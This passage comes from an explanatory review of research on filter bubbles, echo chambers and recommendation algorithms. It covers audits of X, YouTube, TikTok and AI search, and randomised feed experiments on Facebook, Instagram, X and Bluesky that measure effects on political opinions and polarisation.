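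The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggested. Page-level figures are the better guide, since a website such as YouTube has no single slant. They show no general increase in segregation from ranking in 2020, but they do show increases for some kinds of post and some users. Like the 2015 study, this one started from the friends, pages and groups people already had, so it did not measure how much Facebook's recommendations had contributed to those connections. González-Bailón and Lazer also noted that Facebook has since added posts to the feed from accounts users don't follow, selected by the algorithm alone.

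### A later audit of X

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, tested X in November 2024, when its main feed already included such posts. They used 1,120 accounts operated by language models instead of scripted sock puppets. Each model received one of 14 personas, built from census data and a survey-based typology of American political views. It read each post and decided whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or move on. Over 24 days after the presidential election, the accounts saw more than 200,000 posts in the algorithmic "For You" feed and the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order.

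The "For You" feed contained more political, toxic and polarising posts than the other feed. It also amplified right-leaning posts for accounts on both sides, and showed right-leaning accounts fewer left-leaning posts. The algorithm therefore narrowed the political range that right-leaning accounts saw, but showed left-leaning accounts more posts from their opponents, which is the reverse of a filter bubble. An average over all accounts would have hidden this difference.

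The researchers also gave accounts with the same persona different ages, genders or locations, so that only the information visible to X changed. On average, this made almost no difference. Within individual personas, however, significant effects appeared about twice as often as expected by chance, sometimes in opposite directions. X therefore appears to have responded to these traits in some combinations.

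The comparison is imperfect because the accounts chose whom to follow partly from what X had shown them, so the algorithm also influenced the "Following" feed. Right-leaning posts may also have done unusually well in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory, and X has since changed its ranking. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that feeds simply show people posts that match their own politics.

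### Why reviews disagree

In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) coded 129 studies to try to explain conflicting findings. They found that 69 supported the existence of echo chambers, 34 had mixed results and 25 offered little or no support. They concluded that the findings support the hypothesis overall, but that results depend heavily on what researchers measure.

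Studies of homophily, the tendency to connect with similar people, usually find echo chambers. They often use network data, such as who reposts whom. Studies of the content people encounter, and surveys covering all the media a person uses, tend not to find echo chambers. Both findings can be true of the same person, who might repost only allies on Twitter but also read opponents there and watch the same evening news as everyone else.

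The network a study analyses can affect its results as much as the method it uses. One study in the review found separate communities in the relations between Catalan parliamentarians on Twitter, but not in their retweets. On Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, reposting promoted polarisation while commenting fostered consensus, so a researcher who collected only reposts would find more polarisation than one who collected only comments.

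The review also uses "echo chamber" for both echo chambers and filter bubbles, because the literature mixes them. Only eight of the studies focused mainly on recommender systems, so the count of 69 against 25 is mostly evidence about whether like-minded people cluster online, and only weak evidence about whether an algorithm caused the clustering. The Facebook data from 2014 could be counted on either side, because a researcher looking at friendships would find a strong echo chamber and one looking at ranking would find a slight narrowing.

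Most of the research covers Twitter and Facebook, largely because researchers could get their data, and much of it is about the United States. A two-party system makes it easy to sort people into opposing camps, and Hartmann and colleagues call for more research in countries with several parties. They found few studies of short-video platforms.

### Chatbots and AI search

A search engine that writes an answer selects which sources to use and which of their points to include, while a list of links leaves more of that selection to the reader. The largest experiment on how this affects news reading ran at *The Washington Post* from 1 October to 7 November 2024. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 37,561 readers who used the newspaper's own search. Some got ordinary results, and the others got an AI answer that cited up to five articles, with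 the ordinary results below it.

Readers with AI search read about a wider range of topics, counting both answers and opened articles. The effective number of topics per reader (the number of equally read topics that would give the same spread) rose from 4.58 to 5.55. Readers also had more in common, as the share who encountered at least some of the most widely read topics rose from 37% to 55%.

Much of this depends on assuming that readers take in every answer shown on their screen. When only opened articles are counted, the most widely read topics reached 36.9% of readers with ordinary search and 35.1% with AI search, and the concentration of each reader's topics didn't differ significantly. Lee and colleagues inferred an answer's topics from the articles it cited, so they couldn't tell whether it left out a dissenting view. All the articles came from one newspaper, and the experiment changed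 the format of search rather than how much the system knew about the reader, so it didn't test personalisation. It is good evidence that AI answers need not narrow the range of topics, but it didn't test political slant.

On the open web, AI answers also draw on different sources from ordinary search. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Of the websites that Google's AI summaries cited, 29.8% did not appear on the accompanying first page of results, though the cited sites were generally more credible than the first-page sites. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes another audit, by Grossman and colleagues, of 11,500 queries. The sources used by Google Search, its AI summaries and its Gemini chatbot overlapped little, with an average Jaccard index below 0.2, and the two AI systems favoured content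 that Google owns.

*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared Chinese-language AI summaries on the two search engines. A single website accounted for 27.1% of the source references on Baidu, while the most common one on Google accounted for 6.6%. As with Google News, this concentration narrows what all users see.

Chatbots can also narrow what people see, because a user's questions steer the answers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research on AI search in which conversing with the model led users to seek out information that fit their views (selective exposure), even when the model was designed to be neutral. Users do much of this narrowing themselves, as Google's users did when they chose partisan sites from fairly similar results.

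Chatbots with memory also personalise their answers, using what they have stored about the user. *MemBubble* (October 2026) tests the effect of this with a benchmark of 1,000 cases built from real conversations. Across six language models and five ways of storing and retrieving memories, answers generally became less diverse when the model had access to the user's preferences. The loss varied with the length of the history and how much of it the system retrieved, and simple adjustments to how the model generated its answers did not remove it. The benchmark measures the variety of a model's answers under test conditions, so it can't show how much less variety people see in daily use, where they can ask again or look elsewhere.

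## Video recommendations and movement towards partisan or extreme content

Critics of video platforms argue that each recommendation is a little more extreme than the video before it, so that a person who starts with ordinary political commentary ends up watching conspiracy theorists or white nationalists. Zeynep Tufekci made this case in a 2018 *New York Times* article, "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer", and people often call the process a rabbit hole. This is a stronger claim than saying that a feed repeats the same kind of video, which it can do for years without moving someone towards more extreme content.

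Recommenders could plausibly move viewers towards partisan or extreme videos, because they rank videos by predicted response and people respond to provocation. Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025), in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, analysed 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently drew more engagement. That finding concerns what users respond to. To establish that recommendations move viewers, researchers would also need to show that the recommendations are more extreme than the viewing that prompted them, and become more so as the viewer goes on. They would then need to show that real people follow these recommendations and end up with more extreme viewing than they would have chosen for themselves.

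Rabbit holes are easy to confuse with two other patterns, either of which may be harmful. A recommender can reinforce an existing taste, for example by showing more conservative videos to a conservative who already watches them. It can also be skewed, showing everyone more videos from one party.

### Early audits of YouTube

Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) started from a few known radical channels and collected related ones through keyword searches and YouTube's recommendations, according to *AutoLike* (2025), a paper on auditing methods. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) reports that Ribeiro's team found paths from large media channels to extreme content and concluded that YouTube's recommendations contributed to radicalisation.

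The existence of a path of recommendations to extreme content doesn't show how often viewers follow it. Suppose an extreme channel is three clicks away, and at each step one of 20 recommendations leads towards it. A viewer who clicked at random would reach it, on average, once in 8,000 attempts.

Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained thousands of sock puppet accounts to measure whether YouTube recommended extreme and problematic political videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues write that such audits found that accounts that blindly follow the recommender get ideologically biased recommendations. However, real viewers ignore most of what a site recommends, and they might have found equally biased videos without recommendations.

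### When bots stop following the user

Researchers use counterfactual bots to compare what people choose to watch with what YouTube recommends. The bots all start by watching the first half of one real person's viewing history. One bot then watches the rest of that person's videos, while the others follow recommendations.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues drew 24,871 histories of 120 videos each from 4,583 people in their panel, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. For the main experiment in early 2023, they chose 32 centrist histories and 93 far-right ones. The far-right group included 35 people with low far-right viewing, 41 with medium and 17 with high. Videos had partisanship scores centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and those scoring above 0.16 counted as far right.

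The team modelled the gap between the person's own video and a recommendation-following bot's video at the same step as

gap = α + β₁t + β₂C + β₃R + β₄F

Here t is the position in the second half of the history, and C, R and F are the numbers of centrist, right-wing and far-right videos in the first half. The constant α was 0.029 for the top recommendation in the sidebar beside the current video, 0.016 for random choices from that sidebar and 0.047 for random choices from the home page. All three are positive, which means people's own choices were further right than the recommendations.

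The coefficient β₁ is the most direct test of the rabbit-hole effect. If recommendations moved steadily further right than the person's own choices, the gap would shrink with each step and β₁ would be negative. It was 0.000 for all three rules, and the researchers concluded that viewing paths became neither more nor less extreme over time. Rounding could hide a small trend, since 0.0005 per video would add up to 0.03 over 60 videos.

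The gap between the bots' videos and the person's own was largest for far-right viewers and small for centrist viewers. Each far-right video in the first half widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 30 of them added 0.06 to 0.09, or roughly one standard deviation. Results were similar in a separate experiment with far-left histories and in another where the bots subscribed to the heaviest far-right viewers' favourite channels.

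The researchers also examined what happens after someone watches several highly partisan videos in a row. Earlier work had found that these people go on to watch more such videos, possibly because YouTube overreacted to the run. After such a run, however, the bots that followed recommendations diverged further from the person's own viewing, towards more moderate videos. The run apparently reflected a change in what the person wanted.

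These results cover desktop users and the system as it was in early 2023. In 2019 YouTube changed its recommender and claimed that this cut watch time for "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50–70%. Nobody outside the company can run the old version, so the experiment can't show whether critics' earlier accusations were true at the time. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

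### How people reach extremist channels

Records of real viewing are also evidence against a general rabbit hole effect. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite panel studies in which people's consumption of radical YouTube videos did not, on average, increase over many months or during long sessions. This consumption was highly correlated with what they viewed elsewhere on the web.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) used browsing data to study who reaches such channels and how. Their title gives the finding: *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. Someone who arrives from a link on another site has not followed a chain of recommendations. A subscriber has asked for a channel's videos, although a recommendation may have introduced them to it.

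Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) cite the study and one other in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* to support their statement that few users fall into extreme rabbit holes. They add that those few still matter, because people with very one-sided viewing are more hostile to the other party, more vocal and more politically active. A low average is therefore not enough to determine how much harm YouTube does. A site can also help an extremist channel by hosting it and delivering its videos to subscribers, even without recommending it to anyone new.

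### Leaving a bubble

Tomlein and colleagues tested whether a viewer can undo a history of conspiracy videos. In March 2021 they ran ten bots on each of five topics. Every bot watched 40 videos that promoted a conspiracy theory and then 40 that debunked it, for up to 30 minutes each. The team coded recommended videos as 1 if they promoted misinformation, 0 if they were neutral and −1 if they debunked it, and averaged the top ten recommendations:

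| Topic | Start | After promoting videos | After debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

A bubble clearly formed for only two topics, 9/11 and vaccines. For 9/11, the share of recommendations that promoted misinformation rose from 14% to 43%, then fell to 13%. On three topics, the recommendations were better at the end than at the start, mainly because YouTube added debunking videos. Search results hardly changed in response to the conspiracy videos.

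YouTube had promised to reduce conspiracy content, so the team also compared its results with a similar audit from 2019. The team found no significant improvement overall, and recommendations about vaccines had become worse. Some changes had little to do with the algorithm. For example, searches about chemtrails now returned material about a Lana Del Rey song with the word in its title.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested whether far-right viewers' recommendations change when they switch to moderate videos. This is easier than watching 40 videos debunking a conspiracy theory, which someone who believes it is unlikely to do. The researchers' bots followed the viewing histories of 44 far-right viewers for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist's history. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from those a centrist would get, whichever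 history the bot had started with.

The home page changed more slowly. Its average score reached the moderate range after about 30 videos, but an occasional far-right video still appeared after 90, and the effect of the longer history lasted longer. Tomlein and colleagues did not classify the videos on the home page, so they would have missed any similar leftover videos there. A person who has lost interest in extreme videos can therefore change most of their recommendations in a few days of heavy viewing, but will still see an extreme video occasionally.

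### Adding news to people's recommendations

Bots can show what YouTube recommends but not whether people would watch something else if the recommendations changed. Yu and colleagues tested this with a browser extension between November 2022 and January 2023. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users and analysed the 1,188 who kept the extension installed long enough and watched enough videos. For 430 of them, the extension played a news video in a hidden browser tab every ten minutes for two weeks, so that YouTube would register an interest in news. Half of these videos came from centrist outlets, a quarter from outlets on the left and a quarter from outlets on the right. Another 422 people saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and 336 saw no change.

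Among people whose extension played the hidden videos, news became much more common:

| Share that was news | Week 1 | Weeks 2–3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended videos | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Watched videos | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

In the control group, news made up 3.6% of viewing during the two treatment weeks. The banner had no measurable effect, possibly because most participants already agreed that news was important. In week 4 the extension no longer played anything, but news viewing was still about twice as high as at the start. This is good evidence that the recommender affects which subjects people watch, even when they have not asked for a change.

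It had less influence over which side they watched. On a scale where positive numbers are conservative, the political and news videos YouTube recommended to very conservative participants had an average slant of 0.35 before the intervention and 0.24 after it. The videos those participants chose averaged 0.59 before and 0.46 after. Their viewing became more moderate but remained well to the right of YouTube's recommendations, which is consistent with the counterfactual bot results. The week 4 averages are less certain because fewer participants were still active.

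The intervention did not change how much people watched alt-right, QAnon and similar channels. A sample of this size probably contained few regular viewers of them, so the trial provides little evidence on whether different recommendations would help those viewers.

### TikTok during the 2024 election

The objection that people don't follow recommendations is weaker for TikTok than for YouTube. YouTube viewers usually pick the next video, while TikTok picks it for its users, who can only watch, react or swipe it away. An audit of TikTok therefore comes closer to measuring what a user would encounter.

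Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest political audit of TikTok, published in *Nature* as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Every week for 27 weeks, they set up 21 new accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts played up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos on the first day, then played whatever the "For You" feed recommended for six days. Of the 567 runs, 323 produced usable data, with more than 280,000 recommendations.

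On TikTok, Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content aligned with their own party than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content aligned with the opposing party. Much of the difference came from videos attacking one of the parties. According to *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the researchers' own account of the project, Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time.

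The preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the greater popularity of Republican videos could explain the skew. It uses 48 models of what TikTok would have shown if it had chosen videos by likes, comments, shares, followers and similar measures, and none reproduced the full skew. TikTok also uses signals that outsiders can't see, such as how long people watch. The preprint estimates that, for such a signal to explain the skew, the parties would have to differ on it 98 times as much as they did on likes. The audit can't show whether anyone at TikTok intended the result.

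Accounts on both sides received more of their own party's content as the campaign went on. The researchers replaced the accounts every week, so this trend compares new users in May with new users in October. It may reflect what people were posting, and it doesn't show that individual users were led down a rabbit hole. Within a single account's week, recommendations showed a skew and reinforcement but no escalation. The share of political videos jumped after the first day and then declined, although it stayed above the level for accounts with no political history.

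The result is also harder to interpret because the Democratic channels used for training belonged more often to officeholders, and the Republican ones to independent creators. The team could classify only videos with English transcripts, which made up 22.8% of the distinct videos recommended. The same group's earlier audit of YouTube found a left-leaning skew, so video recommenders do not always favour the right.

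### Topics that fade and topics that stay

In a more recent study of TikTok, recommendations differed depending on the account's assigned subject. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 American accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. A language model judged whether each video matched the account's assigned interests, and the account watched, liked and bookmarked those that did.

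One group of 32 accounts began with 25 videos on a single contentious topic, then spent 15 days on the "For You" page, where they also engaged with any cooking videos that appeared. The eight accounts per topic encountered these totals:

| Topic | Videos on the topic in 15 days |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Cooking videos eventually displaced the first three topics, partly because the accounts kept liking recipes. Political videos quickly reached 60–80% of the feed and stayed there, mostly from the side the account had started with. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity explains the rest of the decline in the first three topics, because vaccine hashtags are about as widely used on TikTok as political ones.

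Another four accounts engaged equally with left-wing and right-wing political videos, and TikTok showed them far more from the left, the reverse of the 2024 result. Four accounts over nine days are weak evidence of a lasting skew, and Donald Trump's opponents may have been producing more popular videos in January 2026. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the 2024 skew as a fixed property of the app.

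Audit results also depend on how researchers train their accounts. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), which used 25 accounts, passively watching partisan videos was not enough to produce a politically personalised feed, so the researchers had to add active searches. An audit whose accounts only watch videos could miss political personalisation that a more active user would see.

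### Violent and self-harm videos

Evidence on other extreme material mostly shows that it exists and can appear quickly, but not how often people see it. TikTok for Science's *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?* (2026) examined 964,000 videos about two waves of protest. Explicit calls for violence accounted for at most 0.11% of views on any day. This figure covers the whole audience, and a small number of users could have seen many such videos, so the researchers are asking people to donate their viewing histories.

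Faisal (2026), in an article for the website Paktechstan, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, created six TikTok accounts registered as 13-year-old boys. The group used the accounts to pause on and like videos about appearance and fitness. Self-harm content appeared within five minutes, and harmful "looksmaxxing" videos, about making oneself more attractive, appeared within eight. Because the accounts were built to imitate anxiety about appearance, the test can show how fast a feed reacts but not how many boys get such a feed.

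A larger study of the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai, *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), found that opening the comments on a potentially harmful video of teenagers led to 50% more such recommendations within 24 hours. An account's stated age and gender did not drive exposure. A Chinese regulatory crackdown in 2025 reduced the prevalence of these videos by more than 75%, a larger effect than that of anything the accounts did.

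## Whether changing a feed changes opinions

A feed can show people angrier or more one-sided posts without changing what they think. Most randomised field experiments have found that changing a feed has little or no effect on opinions. The main exception is an experiment on X, in which turning the algorithm on made some political opinions more conservative, but turning it off did not make them less conservative.

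Many of the experiments measure affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party rather than disagreement about policy. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They often give effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 SD moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile.

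### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Meta and a team of outside academics ran several experiments around the 2020 American presidential election. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, the academics chose the questions and had the final say over the text. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons.

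In an experiment from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of users a feed with the newest posts first, while everyone else kept the usual ranking. The chronological group used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political posts, including more from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

Another experiment removed all reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users for three months. They saw much less political news and clicked on less partisan news, but Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works, reports no change in their attitudes. They also ended up knowing less about the news.

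Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reported the most direct test of the filter bubble in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. Facebook's software estimated the politics of 23,377 participants and of their friends, pages and groups. For three months, the researchers moved all content from like-minded sources, political or not, down the feeds of half the participants.

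| Share of posts seen | Usual feed | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

None of the eight main attitude measures, which included affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, changed significantly. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight. Participants reacted to a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the reduction in such posts.

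Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. Politics made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, so even a large change to the feed only slightly changed the political information a person received from all sources. They also tested only a reduction in like-minded posts, because they thought it unethical to make people's feeds more one-sided. Seeing more of these posts might increase polarisation even if seeing fewer does not reduce it.

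Another experiment from the project, by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, appeared in July 2026. For half of nearly 16,000 users, the researchers removed posts from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes changed on either platform. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out that the change removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Posts from sources the fact-checkers had not caught stayed in the feed.

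### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

After the election, Meta temporarily changed its ranking to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. It made 63 such "break-glass" changes while the experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess's team had not reported these changes, even though the changes altered the feed that served as the control.

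Guess's team found that untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues, using separate data on links that Facebook users viewed, estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during the emergency period. Some of that 40.9% difference may therefore be due to the emergency changes rather than Facebook's normal ranking.

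A rough calculation shows how much the emergency changes could have widened the gap. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed would have had 59. If the emergency changes had removed 24% of such posts throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown 59/0.76, or about 78, and the gap would have been 22% rather than 41%. The true correction could be smaller, because the changes began about halfway through, or larger, because false claims surged after the election and may have masked part of the drop in untrustworthy posts. The two studies also defined "untrustworthy" differently.

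Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but readers would not have learned from this caveat that the algorithm being studied changed during the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues add that researchers register their plans in advance, while platforms do not have to register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew it was being studied could improve its ranking for the study.

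The criticism applies most clearly to the finding about untrustworthy sources. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, because people with the chronological feed saw more untrustworthy posts and still did not measurably change their views. But the experiment cannot show how Facebook's normal ranking would have affected attitudes during those weeks. The same problem affects the removal of untrustworthy sources, since Meta had already made them less visible to everyone.

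*Reply to González-Bailón et al*, part of another exchange about the project, argues more generally that research based on a platform's own classifiers is hard for others to replicate. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission". Neil Malhotra, one of the academics, said in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that people may overstate how much social media increases polarisation. He added that the results don't rule out a role in creating it in earlier years.

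### Slanted video recommendations

Some researchers have built their own platforms so that they didn't need a company's cooperation. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, made a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. Participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. A week later they watched a starting video and then picked each following video from four recommendations, up to five in total.

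Some participants got recommendations that mostly took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an equal mix of both sides. The slanted recommendations were more one-sided than YouTube's, so the experiment also tested what might happen if critics were right about the site's earlier algorithm. Participants chose what to watch, so their tastes could interact with the recommendations, which can't happen when researchers assign everyone a particular video.

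In three experiments with 7,851 people, the recommendations affected which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their opinions about the policy, hostility to the other party or trust in the media. The version published in *PNAS* in 2025, which covers four experiments and nearly 9,000 people, reaches the same conclusion.

This is good evidence that one session of slanted recommendations rarely changes minds, but Liu and colleagues say it does not rule out radicalisation through long exposure or among unusually susceptible people.

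### Moving hostile posts up or down

The experiments so far mostly changed which side or kind of source people heard from. Tone may matter more. A polite argument from an opponent might reduce hostility, while an ally's insult about opponents might increase it.

Twitter's ranking did favour hostile posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten newest from accounts they followed. The users rated both sets in random order. Among political tweets, 46% of those the algorithm picked expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38% of those in the chronological set. Reading the algorithm's selection made users feel worse about their political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations.

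The algorithm showed users more anger, but it did not create a filter bubble. Tweets from their political opponents made up 16% of the political tweets it selected, compared with 11% of those in the chronological set.

The researchers also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall than the chronological feed, by 0.06 SD, but rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological feed. Predicting clicks and replies is therefore a poor way to find the political posts people say they want.

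When Milli and colleagues reordered the same 20 or so tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, mainly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common as before. Such a feed could therefore be calmer but also more of a filter bubble. The researchers found they could avoid much of this by using hostility to break ties between tweets that users rated equally. They measured reactions to individual tweets, so their 2025 *PNAS Nexus* paper can't show whether the feelings lasted.

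A longer experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network that lets outsiders build feeds, found a similar effect on content. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The feed ranked by engagement showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People given the engagement-ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently.

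In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether hostile posts also change how people feel about their opponents. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 X users to install a browser extension. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of the average feed.

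After three days with no changes, the extension reordered the feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the feed for half the participants. In the other it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics. The control groups kept their normal feeds.

| | Hostile posts seen | Warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −91.2% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
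| More hostile posts | +23.1% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry and sad, while those who saw more reported feeling angrier and sadder. These emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

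Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility, but a change measured after one week may not last for three years. Both confidence intervals also come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than the estimates.

This result is compatible with the one from Facebook because the two experiments changed feeds in different ways. Nyhan's team moved posts down based on who had posted them, and uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. Piccardi's team removed most of the hostile posts from feeds that contained many of them.

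The largest follow-up found a smaller effect over a longer period. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people used an extension that could change their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on desktop computers, for up to six months from September 2024. Participants got either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives favoured constructive posts, one of which also moved toxic posts down. The other three added news from reliable outlets, posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, or political posts likely to interest both sides.

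Taken together, the five alternative feeds reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party. Individually, only two of the feeds had a significant effect: the one that added news (0.044 SD) and the one that favoured constructive posts and moved toxic ones down (0.042 SD).

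Support for partisan violence, empathy for opponents and knowledge of the news did not change significantly. The changed feeds improved political feelings a little, but participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly those who got added news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All the Meta experiments started with people who already used an algorithmic feed. X let users choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed, so *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) could also include people who had avoided the algorithmic one. X was not involved in the study.

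The polling company YouGov recruited active American users in July 2023. Of those who completed the first survey, 76% used the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people in the final sample, 3,759 had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and 1,206 the chronological one. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

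The design combines two experiments. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

outcome = α + β₁ · (switched on) + β₂ · (switched off) + β₃ · (started on the algorithm) + controls

β₁ compares people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed with people who stayed on the chronological feed. β₂ compares people who left the algorithmic feed with people who stayed on it. If switching the algorithm off undid the effect of switching it on, β₂ would equal −β₁.

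Switching the algorithmic feed on moved people's answers 0.12 SD in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. The estimated effect of switching it off was 0.02 SD and not significant. The switching-off experiment was three times as large, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference. Its published figures imply a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a reversal of 0.12 SD.

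The averages for individual questions show the same pattern:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

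The three groups that had used the algorithm, before or during the experiment, gave similar answers. The group that had stayed on the chronological feed was less conservative on every measure. We would expect this pattern if the algorithm shifts people's views within weeks and the shift then persists. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because people had chosen their original feeds.

Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people supported. The shift in opinions seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The sample was too small to test that difference reliably.

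### How an effect could outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm introduces people to accounts, which they then follow. Suppose it shows someone a post by a conservative activist, and they follow the activist. If they later switch to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will still appear there.

Evidence from the feeds supports the first part of this. A browser extension recorded up to 100 posts from each feed for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the liberal share differed less, at 32.0% and 33.0%. Posts by political activists made up 21.5% of the chronological feed and 27.3% of the algorithmic one, and posts by news organisations made up 26.7% and 11.3%. People who switched to the algorithmic feed then followed more conservative activists, but not more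 liberal accounts or news outlets.

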